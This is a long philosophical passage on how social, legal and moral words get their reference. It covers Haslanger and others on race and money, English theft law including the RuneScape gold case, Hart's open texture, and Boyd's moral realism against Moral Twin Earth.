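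Haslanger calls a type objective if the similarity among its members lies in the things and their relations and doesn't depend on who is describing them. The similarity need not be essential to its members. Nothing could be gold without atomic number 79, but a red hat would still be the same hat if someone dyed it blue, and red things are still a type. The similarity can also consist in how things are related to other things, including people, so a type can be both social and objective.

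Suppose most people in a town think evergreens are plants with needles, but the local gardeners also count hollies and rhododendrons, which keep their leaves all winter. Haslanger says most of the townspeople are wrong about what evergreens are, because there are good reasons to have a word for plants that stay green and the gardeners use "evergreen" that way.

She thinks a case from her own university, MIT, is harder. A rule there allows the grade "incomplete" only for students who have handed in 80 percent of the work. Suppose lecturers often give it to students who have handed in less, each believing the others follow the rule. Strict lecturers will say those grades were errors, while lenient ones will say the practice shows what an incomplete is. They disagree about which cases are paradigms, so studying the paradigms can't settle the argument.

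### What race might turn out to be

Haslanger developed this theory with race and gender in mind. Many people believe that races are biological groups, each with its own nature that explains how its members look and behave. There are no such natures. If that belief fixes what "race" refers to, the word refers to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers who accept this conclusion are called error theorists. Social constructionists such as Haslanger hold that races are real but that social facts make them what they are.

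In *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, Haslanger (2019) starts with people whom nearly everyone in the United States would classify the same way, such as Martin Luther King Jr. as Black and Hillary Clinton as white. She then asks what the members of each group have in common. Her answer is a position in a social hierarchy, in which people are privileged or subordinated because of what others take their bodies to show. If that is the most unified type these examples belong to, "race" has referred to social positions all along. People who thought the word picked out natural divisions would then have been wrong about what it referred to, just as someone who thinks water is an element is wrong about water.

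Haslanger accepts that if racial hierarchy ended, nobody would be Black or white any more. On her parallel account of gender, nobody would be a man or a woman if gender hierarchy ended. People would look as they do now, but we would need these words only to describe the past.

Error theorists can agree about the hierarchy and still deny that "race" refers to it. Haslanger objects that people use race to explain differences in health, wealth and much else, and error theorists must explain these in some other way. False beliefs about race can't fully explain them, since correcting the beliefs doesn't undo the economic effects of centuries of unjust laws. This is a good reason to think that the social groups are real and important, but a weaker reason to think that "race" refers to them, because an error theorist could describe the same groups under another name. *Race and the Problem of Empty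 Concept Dependency* (2024), a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, goes further and argues that what the two sides already agree on favours the error theorists.

### Money and recessions

Amie Thomasson, who gives makers some authority over what their artifacts are, argues that people have similar authority over their own institutions. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, builds on John Searle's account of money. A piece of paper is a dollar bill because people accept a rule that paper printed by a certain bureau counts as money. For any institutional kind K that applies to concrete things, she proposes roughly this:

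*Necessarily, x is K if and only if x meets some conditions C, and people collectively accept that whatever meets C is K.*

Suppose a society accepts that any bill from the bureau is money. By the formula, every such bill is money, so the society can't be wrong that coming from the bureau is enough. And if the society has any money at all, its members must accept some conditions for being money, so they can't all be completely ignorant of what makes something money. A society can, however, have gold while being wrong or completely ignorant about what makes something gold.

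The causal-historical theory can't fully explain what "money" refers to for the people who use it, because there is no money to point at until they accept some conditions for what counts as money. The theory can still work for outsiders. A foreigner could point at a pile of dollar bills and coin a word for whatever has the same institutional features, without knowing what those features are.

This protection from error covers only beliefs about what is sufficient for being money, so people who think that money must be backed by gold may be mistaken. It applies to the group as a whole, so an individual member can still be badly confused. The group can also be wrong about where the institution came from or what it does. A society may believe that God made someone king when its own acceptance did, and it may have no idea how its money affects family life.

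Guala (2010), in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds*, denies that people have even this much protection from error. He argues that it doesn't follow from the theory of collective acceptance, and that it fails for money. It might fail during hyperinflation, for example, when everyone may agree, if asked, that the central bank's notes are money, while shopkeepers will take only cigarettes. Thomasson allows that people can accept a rule through what they do, even if they couldn't state it, so she could say that the notes have stopped being money. But then only the rule people actually follow is guaranteed to be right, and they can be wrong about which rule that is, like the lecturers at MIT.

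Other social kinds can exist without anyone having thought of them. A recession depends on people's beliefs about money and jobs, but not on any beliefs about recessions. Racism requires beliefs about other people, but none about racism. Thomasson calls such kinds opaque, in contrast to transparent kinds like money. A whole society could be in a recession without knowing it, or be wrong about what recessions are, and economists could discover this. If an AI's predictor modelled that society's economy, an honest reporter could say there was a recession even though no one there would have said so.

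"Dollar bill", "president", "driving licence" and "law" belong with "money". So does "sheriff", since, as Haslanger points out, we learn what a sheriff is by looking up the statute. Whether the public's or the officials' acceptance counts is a further question. "Inflation", "racism" and "gentrification" belong with "recession". Some words, such as "landlord", belong in both groups. A landlord has a legal status with accepted conditions, but also an economic role whose effects landlords and tenants may both fail to understand.

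"Race" is hard to classify. For much of American history, people followed a rule, sometimes written into law, that assigned a child of parents from two races to the race ranked lower. In parts of Latin America, a person's wealth and education also affected their racial classification. These look like accepted conditions, so on Thomasson's formula the people who accepted them could not have been wrong about who counted as Black in their society. They could still have been wrong about why someone counted as Black, like the subjects who think that God appointed their king.

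### Who comes to Parent Night

Díaz-León (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, argues that the examples that made externalism convincing don't support Haslanger's use of it. Díaz-León tests this on the word "parent", which Haslanger discussed in 2006. American schools send letters and Parent Night invitations to "parents", and they welcome step-parents, grandparents and legal guardians. Yet a teacher asked what "parent" means may say a biological mother or father. Haslanger concluded that the word, as the school uses it, refers to primary caregivers.

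Speakers associate "water" with a rough description, such as "the clear liquid in lakes and rivers", and H₂O is what fits it. But primary caregivers fit a rival to the description "biological mother or father", not that description itself. Díaz-León concludes that the teacher has simply misdescribed her own usage, and could correct this by thinking about whom she would let in.

The teacher also differs from the patient in Tyler Burge's example, who thinks she has arthritis in her thigh. The patient is wrong because she defers to doctors, who use "arthritis" only for joints. Unlike the teacher, she can't discover her mistake by reflecting on her own usage.

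Haslanger's method might give the wrong answer for "parent". Nearly all the most obvious examples of parents are biological parents, so the type they share is probably the biological one. To conclude that parents are caregivers, a theorist has to include guardians and adoptive parents in the sample, and the reason to include them is that speakers count them as parents. Haslanger said that intuitions about when to apply a word should come second to what the cases have in common. Díaz-León replies that the theorist needs those intuitions both to choose the cases and to choose among the features those cases share.

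This is convincing for "parent", but less so for "race". A teacher can remember whom she invited, but nobody could work out whether segregated housing explains differences in wealth by reflecting on whom they call Black. Social scientists may need speakers' judgements to decide what to investigate, even if they can't work out the answers from those judgements.

### Naming something that did not exist yet

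In *Social Construction and Achieving Reference*, Mallon (2017) argues that constructionists can answer difficulties about reference, including one about the first use of a word. Gold existed before anyone had a word for it, but many constructionists say that race consists partly in the practice of classifying people with racial words and treating them accordingly. If so, there were no races for the word "race" to refer to when someone first used it.

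In *On How to Achieve Reference to Covert Social Constructions*, Díaz-León (2019) offers two answers. One is that a suitable social kind existed before anyone spoke of races. People were already treating others well or badly because of their ancestry, skin colour or place of origin. This required no concept of race, just as prices could rise before anyone had a word for inflation. The first people to use "race" named these groups, but falsely believed that a biological difference justified the treatment.

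The other answer is that the word changed its reference. "Madagascar" referred to part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island. "Race" might similarly have begun as a word for people who looked alike and come to refer to social groups. But Marco Polo, unlike earlier speakers, believed he was talking about an island, whereas most people who used "race" kept the same false beliefs. Díaz-León says that reference can change without a change of belief. On this view, "race" came to refer to social groups once racial classification had created groups that explained more than skin colour did.

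The second answer is right only if a word refers to whichever nearby kind explains the most, even when no speaker intends it to. It also doesn't specify what the kind should explain. The first answer is easier to accept, though it requires that the earlier groups were distinct enough to name.

### Lineages

Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, argues that objective types are too easy to find. Haslanger counts the balls drawn by a lottery machine as a type, since they share the property of having been drawn. By the same reasoning, Bach says, any random collection becomes a type as soon as someone thinks of its members together. Such types are of little use for learning about new cases, just as finding that one red thing is heavy gives us no reason to expect the next to be heavy. By contrast, a biologist who studies a few tigers can expect other tigers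 to be similar, because tigers are alike for a common reason.

Bach thinks the members of many social categories are also alike for a common reason, which is copying. Chevy Novas are alike because they come from the same design, and performances of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" are alike because singers learn it from other singers. These are historical kinds, whose members belong to one lineage, as the members of a species do. On Bach's account, women are a historical kind too. Upbringing fits each new generation into a role that earlier women occupied, so each woman is in a sense a reproduction of the women before her.

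Under Haslanger's 2000 definition, a woman must be someone whom society systematically subordinates. A queen with every privilege might not qualify, and there could be no women in a just society. On Bach's account, the queen is a woman, and women could still exist as men's equals, because a lineage can survive the loss of any one trait. Haslanger chose her definition partly to help fight injustice, but Bach thinks it works against that aim by ruling out such possibilities in advance. He compares this to the mistake of an inexperienced Civil War doctor who has seen only gangrened feet and concludes that feet are gangrened by nature.

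If lineage determines what some social words refer to, something close to the causal-historical theory would still apply to them. Lineage is an underlying feature that things can share without anyone knowing, and that a perfect lookalike can lack. The best candidates are words for particular traditions, such as religions and families of languages. Linguists long classified Armenian as an Iranian language, until Heinrich Hübschmann showed in 1875 that it was a separate branch of Indo-European. They had all been wrong because of the language's ancestry.

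The proposal fails for "money", because two societies that had never been in contact could both have money. Thomasson makes the same point about knives, which separate cultures could each invent. The proposal also fails for "recession", because recessions don't arise by copying earlier ones. It is less clear whether it fails for "woman". If two peoples had developed their gender roles independently, then either the women of one would not be women in the other's sense, or something more than a lineage must unite them.

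Lineages also branch. In the 1850s, knickerbockers were loose breeches for men. According to Thomasson, one line of descent led to sportswear and women's fashion, and another to the underwear that the British call knickers. Even a clear history like this doesn't determine whether the garments are one kind or two.

### Too many types

The people whom Americans classify as Black belong to many types. They largely share ancestry from one part of the world and some visible features, which is roughly all that the philosopher Michael Hardimon requires of a race. They also belong to a group that others have subordinated because of those features. If Bach's approach extends to race, as he suggests it might, they belong to a cultural lineage too.

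Mallon (2020), in *Structurally-Constituted Human Kinds*, adds another candidate for what racial words refer to. If they refer to whatever explains the features that matter most about race, their reference depends on which features those are. Mallon chooses disparities, such as the fact that white families in the United States control seven times as much wealth as Black families. Residential segregation may explain many of these disparities, and it can continue after open discrimination has stopped. On this view, race consists partly of neighbourhoods and the distribution of property, so it could outlast all racial prejudice but would end if those structures did. Mallon acknowledges that focusing on disparities is a choice that leaves out what people value about their racial identities.

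Haslanger conceded in 2005 that paradigms usually belong to more than one type, and suggested two remedies. First, speakers can specify what kind of type they mean, as when they say "this type of liquid". But many speakers would specify a biological type for race, and then error theorists would be right. Second, when speakers don't specify, the word might refer by default to the most objective type. Díaz-León points out that on some views of objectivity, physical and biological kinds are more objective than social ones, so this default could rule out the social kind that Haslanger wanted the word to refer to.

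Samples of gold also belong to many types, but one property explains most of what people notice about them. With race, different types explain different things. Ancestry explains skin colour, and segregation helps to explain wealth. More research would improve both explanations without showing which type "race" refers to.

Some institutional words may not refer to a unified type. Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that institutions classify things such as countries, borders and kings in response to regulatory pressure, with little concern for accurate description. The resulting categories are almost certain to be disjunctive, meaning that a thing can belong by being one sort of thing or a quite different sort.

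Laura and François Schroeter propose that we choose an answer by interpretation. We collect everything a community says and does with a word, including its science, and look for the answer that makes best sense of the whole. Haslanger adopts much of this method but doubts that there is always one best answer, because communities differ in what they care about and what they ask. She also does not think there is one right way to pose the question "What is race?". If she is right, two sociologists could agree on every fact about ancestry, discrimination and housing but disagree about whether a just society would still have races, while both using the word properly.

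## What settles whether something is theft, or who owns it?

Unlike sociologists who disagree about race, lawyers who disagree about theft can at least look up a definition. In England and Wales, under section 1 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive that person of it permanently. Sections 2 to 6 explain the five elements of this definition.

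### The five elements of theft

| Element | What it requires | Sort of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Conduct that ordinary decent people would call dishonest, given what the taker knew and believed | Mental and evaluative |
| Appropriation | Assuming the rights of an owner, for instance by taking, selling or keeping a thing | Usually a physical act, but institutional too |
| Property | Money, goods, debts and "other intangible property" | Institutional |
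| Belonging to another | Someone else's possession, control or legal interest | Partly physical, partly institutional |
| Intention to deprive permanently | Meaning the other person to lose the thing for good, or treating it as one's own to dispose of | Mental |

None of the five elements is purely physical. Appropriation comes closest, but under section 3 a person can appropriate something by keeping it. Someone who takes the wrong coat home by mistake and notices a week later can steal it by keeping it, without touching it again.

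The Act does not fully define dishonesty, but under section 2 a taker is not dishonest if he believes that the law entitles him to the thing, that the owner would consent, or that nobody could find the owner by taking reasonable steps. The belief need not be true. In other cases, the court asks what ordinary decent people would think of the conduct. Dishonesty therefore depends partly on the taker's state of mind and partly on a moral standard he may not share.

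Suppose two people each pick up a laptop in a café and walk out. One knows that the laptop belongs to a stranger and means to sell it. The other is taking her own laptop home. Only the first commits theft, though a camera would record the same movements both times, as with the missing diamond. It still wouldn't be theft if the second person had mistaken a stranger's laptop for her own, or had borrowed it for an hour.

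The rule about wild mushrooms depends even less on the thing taken. Under section 4, someone who picks mushrooms growing wild on another person's land does not steal them unless the picking is for reward, sale or some other commercial purpose. Someone who picks them for supper is therefore not a thief, but someone who picks from the same patch to supply a restaurant may be, so examining the mushrooms can't settle whether they were stolen.

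The question of who owns something can have one answer in a dispute over title and another in a trial for theft, which fits the jurist Alf Ross's view of "ownership" as a link between rules. Under section 5 of the Theft Act 1968, property belongs to anyone who possesses or controls it, as well as to anyone with a legal interest in it. In 1971, English judges upheld the conviction of a man named Turner for stealing his own car, which he had driven away from a garage without paying for the repairs. The Court of Appeal gave further examples in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a case about gold in a computer game. A person can steal illegal drugs from a dealer, although no civil court would help the dealer to get them back. A person can also steal something by accepting a transfer that is valid in civil law and makes them the owner.

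### Deferring to doctors and lawyers

Few people who use the word "theft" know these rules. Many would say that someone who takes a stranger's car for an evening and returns it has stolen it. English law treats this as a separate offence, because the driver doesn't mean to keep the car. People who learn this usually accept that they were wrong, even though they had used the word for years.

Tyler Burge explained such mistakes in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), using the example of a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. She thinks it has spread to her thigh, but when she tells her doctor, he answers that arthritis affects only joints. She accepts this and asks what is wrong with her thigh.

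Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same bodily history and experiences, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for other rheumatic complaints, including the one in her thigh. There, what she tells the doctor is true, but it expresses a different belief, because her word "arthritis" doesn't stand for arthritis. The difference in belief comes entirely from how the people around her use the word.

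This is externalism, as in Putnam's story of Twin Earth, but here the outside facts are about linguistic convention. Oscar's word "water" differs in meaning from his double's because the liquids differ. In Burge's example, the ailments are the same in both communities, but the communities use "arthritis" differently. The word covers many conditions with different causes, including gout, and nothing in an inflamed joint prevents doctors from using a word that covers more ailments. The patient is wrong because she means to follow her community's convention and has misunderstood it.

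Burge thought "contract" worked the same way. Suppose a client believes that only a written agreement can be a contract. Her solicitor tells her that a spoken agreement to sell a bicycle also counts, and she realises she made a contract on the phone last week. She couldn't have learned this from samples if every contract she had been shown was on paper.

A descriptivist might object that the client used "contract" in her own sense, in which contracts must be written, and that what she said was true in that sense. Burge answered that people don't behave as if they had private senses. The client tells the solicitor that she was mistaken, not that they were talking about different things. This is good evidence about people who defer, but some people don't. Someone who declares that all property is theft has not misread the statute, and a lawyer won't change that person's mind by quoting section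 1.

Deference also requires someone to defer to. A client can rely on her solicitor and the solicitor on the courts, but the judges may disagree. In *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge denied that even a consensus among the most competent speakers is final. He imagined someone who knows how everyone uses "sofa" but suspects that sofas are really works of art or religious objects rather than furniture for sitting on. This person is almost certainly mistaken, but the disagreement is about sofas, and evidence could settle it. Judges who disagree about property might likewise be arguing about something that one side has got right, or there might be nothing to get right because no convention yet covers the case.

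### Cases nobody foresaw

In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture. He asked what we would say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. People have no rule for such cases because they have never needed one.

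Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over how many grains make a heap, and they could fix this by agreeing on a number. People don't hesitate over "gold", but it has open texture because even a careful definition can't anticipate everything that might happen, so it may not settle a case nobody thought of.

A causal theorist would say that the strange metal is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, whatever it gives off. A hidden nature can thus settle cases that speakers never considered. If property has no such nature, something else has to settle whether an unconsidered case counts as property.

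The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up Waismann's idea with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he wrote that the rule plainly covers a car but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. A word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. Hart later explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that better drafting would not remove the doubt, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so can't have decided what they want in each. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about a child with an electric toy car, so when one arrives, someone has to choose between the quiet and the child's enjoyment.

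Lon Fuller replied in the same year as Hart's article that a rule's purpose matters even when its words clearly apply. He asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would cover a working army truck that some patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is surely a vehicle, but a judge could allow it by limiting what the rule forbids, without changing the meaning of "vehicle". Similarly, a ruling about theft may concern how far the offence should extend and reveal little about what "property" refers to.

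### Exam questions, an amulet and 705 billion gold pieces

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of an exam paper before the exam, read it and returned it. Nobody could show that he had meant to keep the paper, so the prosecution argued that he had stolen the questions, which were confidential information. The magistrate dismissed the charge, and the prosecution lost its appeal.

The appeal judges gave little explanation, but the Court of Appeal has since supplied one. "Pure information" is knowledge, which exists in people's heads whether or not anybody writes it down, and a person who passes it on still has it. The university did lose the secrecy that made its questions useful, but the court doubted that secrecy could turn knowledge into property. It quoted an Australian judge who had asked whether a secret would stop being property once its owner had told two people, or two hundred.

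In January 2012, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on a case in which two youths had beaten a 13-year-old boy and threatened him with a knife until he gave up an amulet and a mask that he had won in the online game RuneScape. Dutch law defines theft as the taking of a *goed*, a good. According to the Associated Press report *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012), the defence argued that the items were neither tangible nor material, unlike electricity. The same court had ruled in 1921 that electricity was a good that people could steal. The judges upheld the conviction and ordered 144 hours of community service. They held that the amulet could be stolen even though it was virtual, because it had value both inside and outside the game. It could also be stolen from the boy even though the game's publisher still owned it, because the Dutch law of theft protects possession as well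 as ownership.

*Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013), an article on virtual theft, raises the objection that the publisher, as the owner, lost nothing. This objection is weak if taking something from the person who possesses it is enough for theft, since the boy did lose something. The article's other question, why the court preferred theft to an offence such as hacking, is harder to answer. Two Dutch legal scholars argued at the time against calling it theft.

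English lawyers had a different difficulty. Personal property traditionally consisted of things in possession, such as a bicycle, and things in action, which are rights such as debts that the holder enforces by suing. A crypto-token such as a bitcoin is neither, and lawyers disagreed about whether the law already recognised any other kind of personal property. The law firm Linklaters described to Parliament a view that the law already recognised other intangible things, such as milk and export quotas, so a new statute was unnecessary. The firm added that some legal commentators disagreed.

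Parliament responded with the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which took effect on 2 December 2025 and has only one substantive section. A thing can now be an object of personal property rights even if it fits neither category. But the Act does not identify any particular thing as property, and Parliament knowingly left the open texture of the term in place. In *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, the Law Commission, the public body that had recommended the change, explained that the courts would draw the boundaries of the new category. Katie McCay points out in *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* that this category consists of whatever the old ones leave out, and that the boundary of things in action was never settled either.

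The Court of Appeal ruled on RuneScape's gold pieces six weeks later, though under the 1968 Act. Prosecutors allege that Andrew Lakeman, who worked for the game's publisher, Jagex, broke into 68 players' accounts in 2018. They say he took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them outside the game, where they were worth £543,123. Before any trial, the judge had to decide whether gold pieces were property.

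The judge ruled that the gold pieces were not property. He accepted that they met the usual civil tests, since people could identify and transfer them and they had some permanence. But he thought property must also be *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it gets in the way of another's. Jagex can create gold without limit, so one player's wealth doesn't stop another from earning more. The appeal judges replied that the same was true of paper clips. A manufacturer can always make more, and any two are alike, yet each is property because nobody else can use the one you are using.

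Lakeman's lawyer pointed out that when gold passes between players, Jagex's computers delete one piece of code and write another. The court answered that the gold was distinct from the code that represented it. He also relied on the terms Jagex requires players to accept, under which the currency is not their private property. The court held that such terms could not settle what counts as property in the criminal law. It did not have to decide whether the gold belonged to Jagex or the players, because under section 5 it could belong to both.

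In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court refused Lakeman permission to appeal because his application raised no arguable point of law (*Permission to Appeal*, 2026). Until then, a player who wanted to defer to the experts would have found them divided. The trial judge and the appeal judges had disagreed, and the Law Commission had first thought that in-game assets would fail its criteria, then reached no firm conclusion.

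### Did the judges discover the answer or decide it?

Some legal philosophers think that judges in such cases can discover what a word referred to all along. Michael Moore, in *A Natural Law Theory of Interpretation* (1985), applied the semantics of Kripke and Putnam to legal words such as "death". People once considered a person dead when breathing and heartbeat had stopped, but later learned to revive some drowning victims in that state. On Moore's view, those victims had not been dead, because "death" refers to a real kind of event that doctors can understand better over time. He therefore thinks a judge should apply the best available theory of death, even if the legislators had cruder tests in mind.

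David Brink argued in *Legal Theory, Legal Interpretation, and Judicial Review* (1988) that if a word's reference doesn't depend on what speakers believe, they can disagree about a hard case and one of them can still be right. He was replying to Hart's picture, which suggests that when competent speakers persistently disagree about a case, the meaning of the rule doesn't settle it.

Property is not a natural kind, but Moore also allowed for functional kinds, whose members share a role. Perhaps "property" refers to whatever one person can control to the exclusion of others and can lose when someone else deals with it dishonestly. Bicycles, bitcoins and gold pieces fit this description, but exam questions don't. That would explain why Moss was acquitted and why the charge against Lakeman can go ahead. Egbert Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*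 ("The world governed by law has always been virtual"), argues that the computer has changed less than people suppose. He holds that social and legal processes always had virtual elements, which information technology has made easier to see. If he is right, owning an amulet in a game may be no stranger than owning a debt.

The discovery view also explains why the court could apply its answer to events in 2018. If the judges instead made gold pieces into property in 2026, they exposed Lakeman to punishment under a rule that didn't exist when he allegedly acted.

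Hart's followers would say that the judges decided the question, and much of the judgment supports them. The Court of Appeal stressed that the meaning of "property" depends on its context and on the problem a statute is meant to solve. In the Criminal Damage Act 1971, for example, the word covers only tangible things. The judges also argued from consequences, since they thought it would be "surprising and unsatisfactory" if the robbers in the Dutch case could not face a charge of theft or robbery in England. They denied that courts may fill gaps in the law of theft, but they treated public expectations as a reason for reading "property" broadly.

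A defender of discovery could reply that each statute refers to a different kind, or to part of one. Land is clearly rivalrous, yet under section 4 people usually can't steal it. That needn't count against the functional kind, because the Act treats land as property and then makes an exception for it, much as a judge might let Fuller's truck into the park. But if courts may also add exceptions, the functional kind no longer determines who is a thief.

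*Theft of virtual items in online multiplayer computer games* (2012) separates two questions that the rulings tend to combine: whether virtual items are objects that people can steal, which is a question about what exists, and whether the criminal law should count them as such, which is a moral question. Criticism of a ruling can also mean different things. An article in the Solicitors Journal warns that English law risks over-extending property to virtual assets. On the discovery view, this could mean that the court said something false about gold pieces, while on the decision view it could mean only that the court made an unwise choice.

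The Court of Appeal's test fits neither view neatly. The court held that property includes anything people would normally describe as capable of being stolen, unless there is a good reason for an exception. The Act defines stealing as the taking of property, but the test isn't circular, because people learn the ordinary word "steal" from examples like bicycles and purses, without reading the Act. Ordinary usage is not enough on its own, though, because people also talk of stealing secrets, which the court had to exclude.

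The two courts hardly disagreed about how the game works, so better knowledge of RuneScape would not have settled the case. But the appeal judges had a good argument against the trial judge's reasoning, which implied that paper clips are not property when everyone already agreed that they are. Clear cases can therefore rule out some answers to a new one, even when there is no hidden nature to discover. They may still leave more than one possible answer, in which case somebody has to choose between them.

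The word "law" itself raises the same difficulty. In *"Law"* (2003), Jules Coleman and Ori Simchen asked whether it refers as "gold" does, through a nature that legal systems share. If it does, lawyers might all be wrong about what law is. The question bears on the dispute between Moore and Hart, because if law by its nature includes moral principles, as natural lawyers believe, a judge who relies on fairness in a hard case may still be finding the law. Hart would say that the judge is making it. One reason to doubt the comparison with gold is that, although people defer to lawyers about what the law requires, it is hard to name anyone they defer to about what makes something law.

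### Whether later rulings fix what earlier speakers meant

After the Dutch ruling in 2012, the lawyer Therese Wallin told the Huffington Post that no English court would prosecute a similar case. Her prediction now looks wrong. Suppose she had also said that things in a game were not property under the Theft Act. On the discovery view, that claim would have been false of RuneScape's gold when she made it, while on the decision view it would have had no settled truth value, because no English court had yet decided the question.

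Another possibility is temporal externalism, the view that what a word means now can depend partly on how people will use it later. Much of the discussion goes back to an example in Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). Druids on a remote island, who have never seen an aircraft, see a bomber fly in. They call it a great silver bird, and from then on they call planes birds. If they had first found the plane in the jungle, they would have taken it for a house and later denied that planes are birds. Either way, they would think they were using "bird" as they always had.

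Henry Jackman, in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), argues that later usage can help determine what earlier speakers meant. One could instead conclude that their word had no settled application to planes until they met one. On his account, people treat their words as part of a continuing practice and accept its later results as showing what they had been talking about. If he is right, a lawyer who denied in 2012 that gold pieces were property was wrong even then, but partly because of what a court did in 2026.

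This lets the court's ruling apply retroactively without requiring a hidden kind for the judges to find. However, it makes what people meant depend on accidents. It is odd for what a Druid meant by "bird" last year to depend on where a pilot came down this year. It is also unclear which later moment counts, because the prosecution might never have appealed in Lakeman's case, and Parliament may yet amend the Act. Later usage could at most complete a meaning that earlier usage had left open, because if Parliament redefined theft tomorrow to include trespass, nobody would conclude that trespassers had always been thieves.

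Legal practice gives temporal externalism only limited support. Courts routinely apply a new ruling to earlier events, but they have practical reasons to do so, such as treating similar defendants alike. They can apply it this way whether or not the words already had the meaning the ruling gives them.

If a player had asked an honest AI reporter in 2018 whether someone had stolen his gold, the reporter would, if Jackman is right, have needed to forecast a judgment made eight years later. On the decision view, the reporter could have given a complete answer at the time by saying that an employee had used other people's credentials to enter the account, moved the gold and sold it, and that no English court had yet decided whether such gold was property.

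## Do moral words refer to whatever regulates their use?

Parliament can change what counts as theft, but repealing the Theft Act wouldn't make stealing morally right. No court has the authority over "wrong" that the Court of Appeal has over "property". Moral realists think no such authority is necessary, because moral statements are true or false largely independently of anyone's opinions. But they have to explain how a word like "good" or "wrong" comes to stand for one property when its users disagree so deeply about what it applies to. Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) gives an influential causal explanation.

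### How facts regulate a word

The simplest causal theory of moral words copies the causal theory of names. As *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes it, "right" refers to whatever properties people first called "right". This gives the first speakers too much authority. Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, points out that parents can't start out wrong about which child has the name they just gave. But the first people to call actions right could surely have been wrong about which actions were right.

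Boyd relies on what happens after the word is in use. His theory of reference is roughly this:

*A word W refers to a property P if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using W approximately true of P.*

The mechanisms include ways of recognising easy cases, the teaching of beliefs that are roughly true, and deference to people who know more. Boyd says that P regulates the use of W when these mechanisms operate. Speakers can begin with many false beliefs, as long as they have enough true ones for experience to correct the others. Newton's followers, for example, were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

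For "good", Boyd's candidate for P is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these goods support one another, and mutual respect, education and democracy help hold them together. Boyd compares the cluster to a biological species, whose members share many features because interbreeding keeps those features together, although a particular animal may lack some of them. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or whatever holds them together.

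The feedback between how people use moral words and the facts comes from historical experience. Nobody could learn what democracy contributes to people's lives until some limited democracies existed. Boyd thinks people were equipped to see how morally peculiar slavery was only after this experience. Their claims about the good became truer because they had seen more of what human beings need and can do.

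Things other than human well-being also influence moral talk. In the sixteenth century, people spoke of the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings seems to have regulated that talk more than anyone else's well-being did. Boyd replies that the doctrine could help kings only because talk of rights was already connected somehow to everyone else's needs. Otherwise, telling people that the king had a right would not have impressed them. This is a plausible account of propaganda, but it shows only that human well-being is one of the influences on moral words. Boyd needs it to be the influence that determines what they refer to.

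Boyd expects some moral questions to have no answer. An action may promote some of the goods in the cluster and damage others, just as a population of animals may be halfway between two species. The accurate response in such a case is to describe how the action resembles and differs from clear cases of goodness.

Boyd also allows that someone could recognise goodness without caring about it. Most people rely on sympathy to tell how others are faring, and sympathy also moves them to help. But he thinks a nonhuman system could work out the same facts from a theory of human psychology and be indifferent to them. If he is right, an AI reporter could answer questions about what is good as long as its predictor modelled human needs well enough.

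### Moore's open question

In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that goodness can't be a natural property, such as pleasantness. His open question argument, which *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* sets out in steps, runs like this:

1. If "good" has no definition in natural terms that is true simply because of what the words mean, then goodness is not identical with any natural property.
2. "Good" has no such definition. Anyone who understands the words knows that a bachelor is an unmarried man, but people who understand "good" and "pleasant" can still ask whether what is pleasant is good.
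3. So goodness is not identical with any natural property.

Boyd and his allies, often called the Cornell realists, reject the first premise. A competent speaker in 1750 could sensibly have asked whether water was a compound of two gases. The question was open because the meaning of "water" didn't settle it, and chemists later found that the answer was yes. Similarly, "good" might refer to Boyd's cluster of human goods even though people who understand the word can doubt that it does. Moore's test shows whether two expressions have the same meaning, but expressions with different meanings can still refer to the same property.

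Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property, but one that nobody could define in the vocabulary of physics, so he doesn't expect research to produce a moral equivalent of "H₂O". His reply to Moore therefore needs only one part of the comparison with water, which is that facts speakers don't know can settle what their word stands for.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this comparison in papers from 1991 and 1992. They imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good", "right" and "wrong" much as we do. The inhabitants use these words to judge actions and institutions and to reason about well-being, and they normally act on their conclusions. A visitor from Earth would readily translate the words as moral words.

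Horgan and Timmons suppose that the two peoples' moral words differ in which property regulates their use. On Earth the property concerns consequences, such as whether an action produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it concerns duties, such as whether everyone could follow the principle behind the action. The twins may also be more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than Earthlings. Suppose that killing one innocent person would save five. An Earthling says the killing would not be wrong, and a twin says it would be.

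Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, breaks the argument into premises. Adapted to this example, they are:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. A property of consequences regulates "wrong" on Earth, and a property of duties regulates "wrong" on Moral Twin Earth.
3. These are different properties.
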